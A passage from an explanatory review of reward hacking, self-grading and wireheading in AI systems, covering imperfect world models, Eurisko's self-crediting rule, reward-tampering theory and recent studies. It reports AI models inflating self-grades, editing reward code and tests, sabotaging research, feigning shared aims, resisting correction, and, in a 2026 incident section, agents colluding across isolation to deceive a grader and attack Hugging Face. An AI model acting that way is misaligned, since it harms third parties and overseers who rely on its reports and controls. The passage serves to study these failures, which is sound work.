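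These theorems are convincing about agents with such models. The experiments give much weaker evidence that language models are such agents. Xu and colleagues ran the security game on six models, and the "overconfident" ones exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when they were certain to get caught. But the prompt told them that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so the result shows that they followed their instructions. Similarly, the prompt for the "pessimistic" models said that safety was their highest priority, which could explain their caution without any belief about risk.

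The experiment with the assistant is better, because the models were prompted to look at what had earned approval. As the theory predicts, they switched most often when neither action won much approval, and their behaviour varied widely when both did. However, a model that repeated an action that had just worked and otherwise switched would behave in much the same way. The models were also given only the last ten rounds, so they couldn't build up evidence over a longer period.

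### Remedies

One remedy is to use several models. If four models made independent errors of the same size, averaging their estimates would halve the errors, and the best-looking of 100 equal plans would look 1.25 too good instead of 2.5. Models trained on the same data probably share many of their errors, so the real gain should be smaller. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) reports that combining saved versions of a model works better than spending the same computing power on one, although running M versions takes M times as much computing power as running one.

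Another approach is to penalise plans whose predictions seem unreliable, but it is hard to decide how cautious to be. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a strict limit throws away useful simulated experience, while a loose one lets in states the model can't predict.

Tian and colleagues' penalty relies on consistency instead of novelty. Their models predict one new state for every five actions. A small extra network estimates the sum of those five actions from two successive predicted states, and the planner penalises any plan whose actions add up to something else. In the task with two rooms, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, with at most 3.1% more planning time. Keeping actions within the range of the training data, without the penalty, raised it to 52%. The errors in this task came from training data in which the recorded positions didn't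 match the images, and a model retrained on corrected data reached 82%.

Designers can also have the agent plan less far ahead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a wrong model will almost always rank some strategies in the wrong order if the agent has a wide enough choice, but the differences may be tiny. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the paper calculates how many steps ahead an agent can safely plan:

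H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

Here δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next step, and ε is the largest reversal that the designers will tolerate. If δ is 0.01 and ε is 1, H is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. Within this horizon, one strategy can't beat another by more than 1 point of total reward in the model while losing to it by more than 1 point in reality. Extending the horizon to 21 steps would require cutting δ to a quarter of its value.

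The most direct remedy is fresh data from the real world. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a program entirely inside a learned model of a battle game between two teams of five heroes. At first, its results in the real game repeatedly collapsed, from about 30 wins in 60 games to eight or fewer. None of Kieto's measurements in the simulation reflected the collapse. The program was learning to avoid fights, because the simulation penalised deaths and gave too much credit for safe play.

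To measure the value of fresh data, Kieto took a program that won 53% of its real games and continued its training in two fixed models. Training in the original model left it at 49.0%, while training in a model retrained on the program's own real games brought it to 58.2%. Kieto then kept updating the model during training, removed the penalty for deaths, and penalised the program for moving too far from the best version so far in real games. The final program won 70.2% of 600 games on one side of the map. It won none on the other side, where its opponent also won none when playing against a copy of itself.

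This took about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the program, and the model still had large gaps. It produced only 17% as many stuns as the real game, and its heroes died less than half as often. The program rarely stunned an enemy before killing it, and lost 3.3 heroes for every one it killed. Kieto thinks the program learned these habits from the model's errors, but hasn't yet tested this by correcting the errors and retraining the program.

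## Programs that grade themselves

The search for a Doom controller favoured controllers that benefited from mistakes in their score, but they couldn't edit the score itself. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976, contained rules that could edit the records used to calculate their own scores. One of these rules gained a high score by doing so.

Eurisko looked for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, chip design and a war game between fleets of spaceships. It applied rules of thumb, such as "an operation that has often succeeded is worth generalising". The rules could also work on each other, so Eurisko could invent new rules and delete old ones. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that each rule and concept had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000 that recorded how useful it had been, and that Eurisko tended to prefer rules with a higher Worth.

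Some of these scores depended on events that the rules couldn't simply rewrite. In the war game, energy guns started with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that a ship with enough armour was immune to them. But a rule could also gain Worth from discoveries that listed it as a discoverer.

H59, one of the first rules Eurisko invented, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what made the rule so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

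Eurisko generated many rules and favoured the ones with high scores, so a rule that raised its own score would be favoured. Eurisko could produce such a rule without understanding its own scoring.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the rules could change any part of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against them. He eventually solved the problem by adding a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. He also read the results after about every 12 hours of running, deleting bad rules and rewarding good ones. When Eurisko's fleet won a national tournament in 1981, Lenat credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

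### A language model that sets its own reward

Developers now often have language models assess their own work during training. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model's self-assessment is also its reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence.

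Each model trained for 500 rounds on a set of 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside grade |
| Honest | Yes | An outside grade |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The model wrote its answer first and then, in the last two conditions, a grade between 0 and 1. If the reward was above its recent average, training made the whole response, including the grade, more likely. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade counted.

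The effect was largest in summarisation. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an outside grade as the reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. The average self-grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when it set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't, so more than half of the gap was present without any incentive to inflate the grade.

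Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to ordinary overconfidence, but some of it may come from the outside grade. That grade measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a decent summary in different words can score low, and a model that gave it 0.75 would look badly overconfident. The "Honest" condition also gave no more reward for an accurate self-grade than for an inaccurate one.

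Inflation was milder for film reviews, where self-grades in the Selfgrade condition exceeded accuracy by about 0.20. When the grade didn't count, the gap was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worse on ambiguous tasks because the reward for honest work is less certain.

### Why faking beats honest work

Africa and Ting also prove a lemma about agents that can control their own reward. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, which is less than 1. Faking is always possible and always earns 1, while honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1.

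An agent that always fakes earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent that works honestly for one step, and then does whatever pays best, earns at most

r + γ/(1 − γ)

Suppose an agent can fake a reward of 1 at every step, while honest work earns at most r per step. With discount factor γ, faking from the start earns a total of 1 + γ/(1 − γ). Working honestly for one step and then faking earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ), so the agent loses at least 1 − r. If r is 0.2, it loses at least 0.8. An agent that stays honest forever loses at least (1 − r)/(1 − γ), which is 8 if γ is 0.9.

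Unlike the delusion box, whose existence the agent could doubt, the fake in the lemma always works, so any r below 1 is enough.

The lemma doesn't imply that the agent's work gets worse. A language model that writes its grade after its answer can answer well and still give itself a 1. Mistral's arithmetic accuracy was 0.75 in the Selfgrade condition, even though it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as additive sources of reward. But a correct answer brought no reward by itself in this condition. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and 500 rounds of training didn't remove that ability.

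The lemma also describes the best strategy, which training might not find. Here the strategy was easy to find, because a model that sometimes gives itself a 0.7 and sometimes a 0.9 only has to give the 0.9 more often. Africa and Ting acknowledge that this is a simple form of tampering and that they tested only two small models. They also warn that removing the link between grades and reward may not be enough for a more capable model, which might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

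### Agreement as a reward

A model can also be the source of its own reward without writing a grade. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had models answer each question 64 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every response that matched it. This requires no answer key, so they could train on the test questions themselves. Some of the gains were very large:

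| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 (mathematics) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training a model on its own answers "sharpens" what it already prefers. If p is the probability that the model gives its most common answer, training to completion after each vote among the model's answers would multiply the odds of that answer, p/(1 − p), by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 57%, 73% and then 84%. Real training goes only part of the way after each vote, but the answer's probability still approaches 100% as long as it keeps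 winning.

Suppose the model initially gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each wrong answer less often. Training then raises its accuracy on that question towards 100%. If it initially gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, training lowers its accuracy towards zero. The reward rises in the same way in both cases.

Other methods reward confidence directly. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. These methods give a higher reward when the model concentrates its probability on a few options. A study by He and colleagues used one of these methods to train a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct on only three problems. On the other 22, it only made the model more confident in an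 answer that was already right or already wrong.

Sharpening can still help with other problems. When He and colleagues trained the model on each of six problems where the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong, it learned to solve two problems that it hadn't trained on. The right answers to those two were presumably already the model's most likely answers, and sharpening only had to make them more likely.

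Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found that most of the early gains from confidence rewards came from models following instructions better, while their reasoning improved only a little. Models that developers had already trained to follow instructions gained little or got worse.

### Why the gains don't last

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most models improved for about 20 training steps and then declined, eventually performing worse than before training. The models also used words such as "but" and "wait" less often, which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. One model that specialised in mathematics kept improving throughout.

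Rewards for agreement usually keep working for longer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used one to roughly double a model's accuracy on three mathematics tests, and progress at first matched that of training with an answer key. On a set of about 17,000 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward for agreement suddenly jumped. By the end, the model responded to every question with what looked like random text, followed by nearly the same final answer.

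When a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, its best possible strategy is to give the same answer every time, which doesn't require solving anything.

Better settings can delay the collapse. He and colleagues tuned five kinds of self-generated reward separately, and nearly all settings eventually failed. Even the most stable combination lasted only about 1,000 steps. The type of failure depended on the reward formula. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words in a response favours short responses, because each extra word makes the product smaller. Averaging a measure of confidence over the words favours repetition, because a model can assign a very high probability to a word it has just written several times.

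When trained on 128 problems or fewer, He and colleagues' model remained stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it always learned to exploit the reward. It was stable even on 32 problems where its majority answer was almost always wrong. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model soon agrees with itself on every question in a small set and then has nothing more to learn from the reward. With a large set, they suggest, the model keeps meeting new questions, and the easiest way to agree with itself is to give them all the same answer.

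Another remedy is to stop the model from influencing the vote. Shafayat and colleagues collected the majority answers from the original model once and used them throughout training. This was much more stable and worked about as well. Like a cleaning robot that scores its present predictions, the model could no longer gain by changing its judgement. But the original model's mistakes remain in the labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the collapse mainly to such mistakes. It reports that the share of correct majority answers fell steadily before performance did, and that training became stable when the researchers ignored the wrong ones, though they needed an answer key to identify them.

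### Paying for rare answers

Designers can also add a bonus for unusual answers, so that the model doesn't settle on one. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how large the bonus has to be. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and seven of the answers agree. Each of the seven earns a reward of 1 and the odd one out earns 0. Every answer also gets a bonus of c × ln(1/share), where the share is the fraction of the eight responses that gave it:

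Bonus for the odd answer: c × ln 8

Bonus for each of the others: c × ln(8/7)

The difference is c × ln 7, or about 1.95c. The odd answer therefore does better overall once c exceeds 1/1.95, or about 0.51. In an experiment with a small mathematics model, the threshold turned out to be between 0.45 and 0.6, as predicted. (This applies if designers add the bonus before the training algorithm rescales the rewards. Adding it afterwards requires a value more than twice as large.)

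Without the bonus, the model gave almost the same answer every time on 66% to 79% of the problems that hadn't started out that way. With c at 0.6, this happened on at most 2%. The correct answer also appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 71% of problems, compared with 56% without the bonus. The effect on accuracy was less encouraging:

| Model | Accuracy of a single answer | Accuracy when a separate model picks from 32 answers |
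|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | 60.3% |
| Trained for agreement | 48.1% | 52.6% |
| Trained for agreement, with the bonus | 36.5% | 56.9% |

The model trained for agreement gave the best single answers, but the untrained model did best when something else could choose among its answers. Hwang and Hwang picked problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them, which probably made the training look worse than it would on an ordinary test.

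The bonus can't correct a wrong majority, because both the vote and the bonus depend only on how many responses gave each answer, not on which answer is correct. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in a simplified model of training on a single problem, the answer that is most common at the start remains the most common.

### Is an inflated grade a belief?

A model that gives its own poor summary a 1 might believe the summary is excellent, or it might have learned only that writing "1" is rewarded. Self-deception requires a belief, so only the first case would count. The second is closer to the chess player forcing its reward signal to 1. The difference matters in practice because a model that merely reports a false grade may still have accurate information about its work that people could obtain another way.

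Africa and Ting measured only the written grades, which fit either explanation. To distinguish the two, researchers could train a simple program to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is good. If its predictions stayed accurate while the model gave every answer a 1, the model would be changing only the grade it reports.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was trained for agreement on science questions and ended up giving 0 as its final answer to every question, which earned it the full reward. In one case, when asked how much sugar a solution needed, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams in its reasoning and then answered 0. This looks like a false report, since it's hard to say the model believed the answer was 0.

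Training a model for confidence seems to change how it answers as well as the confidence it reports, because the reward comes from the same probabilities that the model uses to choose its words. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. The disappearance of "but" and "wait" supports this, because an overconfident model is less likely to reconsider. If these probabilities count as beliefs, the shift is self-deception, because the model's confidence rises without any new evidence. But they are probabilities of words, and high confidence in the next word doesn't imply high confidence that the sentence is true.

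Research on *calibration*, which means how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy, shows that even an honest grade can be a bad reward. A common way to encourage honest grades is to penalise the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability p, the average penalty is

p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c²

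The average penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its probability of being right, p. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 0.7 and 0.30 if it states 1, so it has no reason to exaggerate its confidence.

But with c equal to p, the penalty is p × (1 − p), which is also zero when the model is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore avoid the penalty by giving a useless answer and stating zero confidence in it. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes a similar case. Developers first trained a model to answer correctly, then rewarded it only for the accuracy of its stated confidence. It began to refuse questions or give trivial answers, with stated confidence as low as 0.003. These confidence ratings were presumably accurate, so the model had deceived neither itself nor anyone else, but it had stopped doing the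 task. The paper's remedy is to reward correct answers at the same time.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a subtler version. Under one of the reward schemes, a small model learned to decline questions it could have made an educated guess on.

### When checking is easier than doing

Self-evaluation is more likely to work when a model can check an answer more easily than it can find one. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 49 from 4, 6 and 25 takes some searching, but checking that 25 + 4 × 6 = 49 is quick.

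He and colleagues trained two small models on 4,000 of these puzzles. Each model wrote a solution and then judged, in a separate prompt, whether the solution was correct, and this verdict set the reward. After about 200 steps the verdicts became less accurate, as the models began to find wrong solutions that the check accepted. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered, and the models' true success rate kept rising. Both models did better with this reward than with a reward for confidence.

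Africa and Ting's models could raise their reward by writing a higher grade, because training reinforced the grade along with the answer. A Countdown solution has to pass a separate check, and a model that can do the arithmetic passes most reliably by giving a correct solution.

The check still has to be good enough. The accuracy of the rewards settled only somewhere above 50%. The smaller model succeeded with one wording of the checking prompt but not with another. A version of the same model that already followed instructions well succeeded with both wordings, and went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to solving more than 80%.

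Many tasks have no check this simple. To check a summary, a grader has to go back to the article and use much the same judgement as writing the summary takes. For mathematics, designers can use a program to check answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such a check to majority voting, so that a popular wrong answer can lose to a correct one that fewer responses gave.

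## Language-model agents and outside graders

Unlike the models that grade themselves, most language models get their reward from a person, a test program or another model. A model whose goal is a high grade then has the same reason to interfere with its grader as the chess player has to interfere with the judge. But researchers disagree about whether training a model with rewards gives it the goal of getting them.

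### Why a capable agent might seize its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, imagine a box that displays how well things are going in the world as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the display and sends the number to an agent as its reward. The agent has to work out what determines its reward, and everything it has seen is consistent with the reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out which is correct by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

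This test is tempting even if the agent thinks the second explanation is very unlikely. In a made-up example, the agent earns 0.6 per step honestly and has 1,000 steps left. If the card works, the agent gains 0.4 on every step, or 400 in total. If it doesn't, the agent loses at most the 0.6 it could have earned on that step. With p as the probability that the card works, trying it pays when

400 × p > 0.6 × (1 − p)

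This is true once p exceeds about 0.15%. If the card works, the agent has a reason to keep it there and to stop people from removing it. Cohen and colleagues think this could end in catastrophe, under these assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for what it sees.
- It plans rationally and understands what it could learn from an experiment.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers prefer.
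- The experiment is cheap.
- An agent with enough ways of acting on the world can find some way to take over its reward.
- It can outdo the people who try to stop it.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, cite this work in arguing for AI systems that explain the world without pursuing goals. They argue that if an agent can tamper with its reward and stay in operation, doing so is the best strategy for maximising reward. They also warn that an agent may behave well in training while learning a different goal from the one its developers intended, so an agent trained with rewards might end up pursuing something other than reward.

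All six assumptions are debatable, but most of the dispute is about an earlier premise, that the agent plans its actions to get as much reward as possible.

### Reward as a way of shaping behaviour

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A reward optimizer that developers reward for eating pizza, for instance, would skip the pizza if it could get the reward anyway. Turner argues that training won't usually produce agents like this, however capable they become.

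The argument depends on how the training works. As in Africa and Ting's experiment, training makes actions more likely if they led to an above-average reward and less likely if they led to a below-average one. This happens even if the model never receives the reward as an input or reasons about it.

Suppose a robot cleans a room 1,000 times in training and never touches the computer that calculates its reward. Tampering with the computer would have earned it more reward, but training can't reinforce an action the robot never took. It reinforces whatever led the robot to clean, which might be a preference for clean rooms or a habit of picking things up off the floor. It might also be a desire for reward, since a robot that wanted reward would have cleaned too.

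Turner's argument works well against the idea that RL agents have reward as their goal by definition. It is less reassuring about language models, because their training data includes a lot about how developers train them. A model that reasons about what its grader rewards will often get a better score, and training will then reinforce that reasoning.

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free methods, in which the agent doesn't plan with a separate world model. The essay therefore doesn't cover AIXI and other agents that search for the plan with the highest predicted reward, the kind Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

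### Desires that reward corrects

Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021) makes a similar case about agents that do plan with a world model. The agent learns how the world works and learns to predict its rewards. Unlike some of the gridworld agents, it can't use the real reward function to evaluate an imagined plan, and it learns what brings reward only from experience.

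Byrnes describes this system as an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. The desires are attached to concepts in the agent's world model, such as candy or friendship. The demon can see the reward and how far the agent thinks it is getting what it desires. If the agent desires something at 10 points and gets a reward of −5 from it, the demon lowers that desire. But the demon doesn't understand the world or the desires, so it has to use a crude rule, such as adjusting the desire for whatever the agent is thinking about when the reward arrives.

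The whole system, including the demon, tends towards higher reward. The agent inside it chooses plans by its desires, which may have nothing to do with reward. Like Hibbard's agent, it scores the future that its present model predicts, but it has a utility function shaped by past rewards, not one written by designers.

Byrnes complains that even experts sometimes write as if RL agents plan to maximise future reward, and cites Armstrong and colleagues' paper about the child and its parents as an example. A reader of the essay replied that such analyses probably don't apply to RL agents directly, but can apply to planning agents built to maximise reward.

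### When would such an agent wirehead?

The reward signal is part of the world, so the agent can form a concept of it and come to desire it. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward all else being equal, from a strong one, in which the agent cares about nothing else. Byrnes expects the weak kind to be more likely, because the agent will also be thinking about food, friends and much else when rewards arrive.

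The order in which the agent learns things also matters. Suppose candy brings a reward of 10, and each time the agent eats a piece, the demon closes half the gap between the agent's desire for candy and the reward. The desire rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and reaches 9.99 after ten pieces. If the agent then discovers that eating candy always sets off a certain signal in its own circuits, the signal gains almost no appeal, because the demon has a gap of only 0.01 left to close.

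If the agent had known about the signal from the start, the demon might have divided the credit equally, leaving the candy and the signal with about 5 points each. The agent would then have a weak wireheading drive. It would trigger the signal without the candy if it had to give up little to do so, but not if it had to give up something worth more than 5 points.

Timing could also work against wireheading. If the demon credits whatever came just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself arrives slightly too late to get the credit.

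None of this protects an agent that triggers the signal by accident. The agent expects no reward, receives 10, and the demon makes whatever it was doing more attractive. Something like this presumably happened to the rat that kept returning to its corner. An agent that understands the demon could foresee the danger and stay away, for the same reason Hibbard stayed away from methamphetamine.

The same foresight could make the agent resist its developers. Byrnes points out that people may not mind if their taste in ice cream changes, but would mind if something made them stop loving their children. An agent that knows about the demon will by default try to sabotage it, unless the agent has also come to like being corrected. So an agent that doesn't want reward can still be dangerous. Byrnes suggests that developers might find the concept of the reward signal inside the agent's model and fix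 its desirability at neutral, though this would require much better tools for reading such models.

### Three reasons to cheat

Suppose a coding model can't get its program to pass a test, so it changes the test. It may want a high score. It may want to complete the task and have found no honest way to do it. Or changing tests may just be a habit that worked in training. The cheat looks the same in each case, but these motives would lead to different behaviour if the situation changed:

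| Motive | Grader starts to reward honesty over success | No grader | The usual cheat doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score | Admits failure | Has no reason to cheat | Looks for another cheat |
| Completing the task | Still cheats | Still cheats | Looks for another way to finish |
| Habit | Still cheats in familiar situations | Still cheats in familiar situations | Tries it anyway |

A model can have more than one of these motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses motives similar to the first, such as wanting training to reinforce each of the model's actions, or wanting the developer to deploy the model regardless of its reward.

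### From small cheats to larger ones

In an early experiment in 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model that learns minor cheating will go on to more serious cheating. They trained a model on a series of tasks with rewards it could exploit, at first by flattering users' political views and eventually by falsifying a checklist. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward, something it had never practised. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered tests that would have revealed the change. A model without the earlier training never edited the code in 100,000 trials.

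The training clearly made a difference, but a rate of about one in 700 is weak evidence of a general desire for reward. The model had learned to edit a checklist that was preventing a good result, and it may occasionally have treated the reward code the same way.

In Anthropic's 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers taught a model about possible cheats through specially written documents or prompts, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training runs where those cheats worked. As expected, the model learned to cheat in this way, which is usually called "reward hacking". According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model's scores on all of Anthropic's tests for other bad behaviour rose sharply at the same point in training.

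The model cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals of its own and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own project, it tried to sabotage it about 12% of the time. The sabotage earned it no reward, so reward-seeking can't fully explain the behavior.

One of the remedies is better evidence about motive than the misbehaviour itself. The abstract that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappears. The same cheats earned the same rewards with or without the prompt, so the reward alone didn't determine how the model generalised. This fits Byrnes's picture fairly well, because the demon's corrections depend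 on what the agent is thinking about when the reward arrives.

Preventing the cheating also worked, and so did more varied safety training. Safety training with only ordinary chat prompts was less successful, because the model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger case occurred outside a planned experiment in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly.

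OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 records of what agents did, including their written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

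The agents worked out the secret codes within hours. OpenAI's scorer checked only the codes, so the agents could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that a grader would read their records and reject any code they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to deceive this grader, which OpenAI wasn't using.

This detail is useful because the agents were wrong about the grader. An agent that wanted only to retrieve the code would already have succeeded, and one following the instructions wouldn't have taken the code this way. The agents kept going because they thought they would fail the grading.

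METR also looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruits. An AI model classified the reasons in their written reasoning, and most agents had several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
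| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of the agents, the main reason was to learn about the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, also says in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick or tamper with it.

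These numbers are approximate. The investigators had no time to check the classifications closely, and the two main categories overlap. They also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the incident were running on the same model. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. (The other 95% used an internal OpenAI model that the investigators couldn't question.)

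Some behaviour doesn't fit a simple desire for a high score. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempts, so that others could learn about the scorer. One had a large budget left but decided to sacrifice its run. It thought it had already disqualified itself by seeing the secret code, and reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another abandoned a similar experiment because the risk to its own task seemed too high.

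An agent with nothing left to gain could help without losing anything, but if it cared only about its score, it would have no reason to. Some agents described their actions as altruistic. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, so a habit of cooperation could also explain the help. METR did not examine this possibility because the agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

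The agents understood that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one other recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already described models that cheated even though they knew users wouldn't want them to, so misunderstanding the instructions is not a good explanation for this behaviour.

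Most attempts at concealment targeted the imagined grader and automatic security checks. The investigators found little reasoning about hiding from people, although they might have missed some. They found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

### Testing for the motive

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested whether training that rewards cheating could have led to attacks like this. They trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable, then put it in simulations of recent incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. The model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The version from before this training never launched an unauthorised attack.

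The model's written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. But it behaved well in tests that had no clear grader or where misbehaving wouldn't bring a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no signs that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or get reward beyond the task it was working on. Of the three motives, a desire for a high score fits this pattern best.

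It also differs from the 2025 result, where the misbehaviour spread to sabotage that earned no reward. The 2025 researchers had taught their model about cheating before training it on exploitable rewards, which may partly explain the difference. Such training doesn't always produce the same motive.

Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible cause of the real incidents. They meant their model to resemble one from a developer that had made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

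Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested the motive more directly by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain way of writing code, while the user or developer prefers another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes code the way its grader supposedly likes, the copies are following the grader over the user or developer.

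Using opposite preferences makes the test much stronger. A model taught only that graders like a certain style might have adopted that style because it assumed users liked it too, or because the documents mentioned it so often.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training, before any safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the difference stayed small throughout.

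In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that ran the study with OpenAI, reports how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
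| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Habit can't easily explain the last row, because the two copies had the same history until they read the documents. A desire to complete the task doesn't explain it either, since the late version nearly always gave up on the task when it thought the grader preferred honesty. In that condition, the late version was more honest than the earlier one, but apparently only because it expected honesty to be rewarded.

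The method also gave sensible results on models whose motives the researchers knew more about. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat, and this version showed an average difference of 86 points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A second model with similar training changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned cheating less thoroughly.

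Højmark and colleagues point out that cheating and seeking reward can occur separately. A model might always skip difficult tests out of habit rather than for reward, while a reward-seeker might behave perfectly because it expects the grader to check.

Their test can't show why a model cares about its grader. The model might want approval for its own sake, or to avoid changes to some other goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the first explanation more likely for current models. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* is more cautious about o3 and concludes that "we can't tell what it is". The difference matters because a model with another goal might behave well for a long time and change only when it had more freedom.

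### How often do agents cheat?

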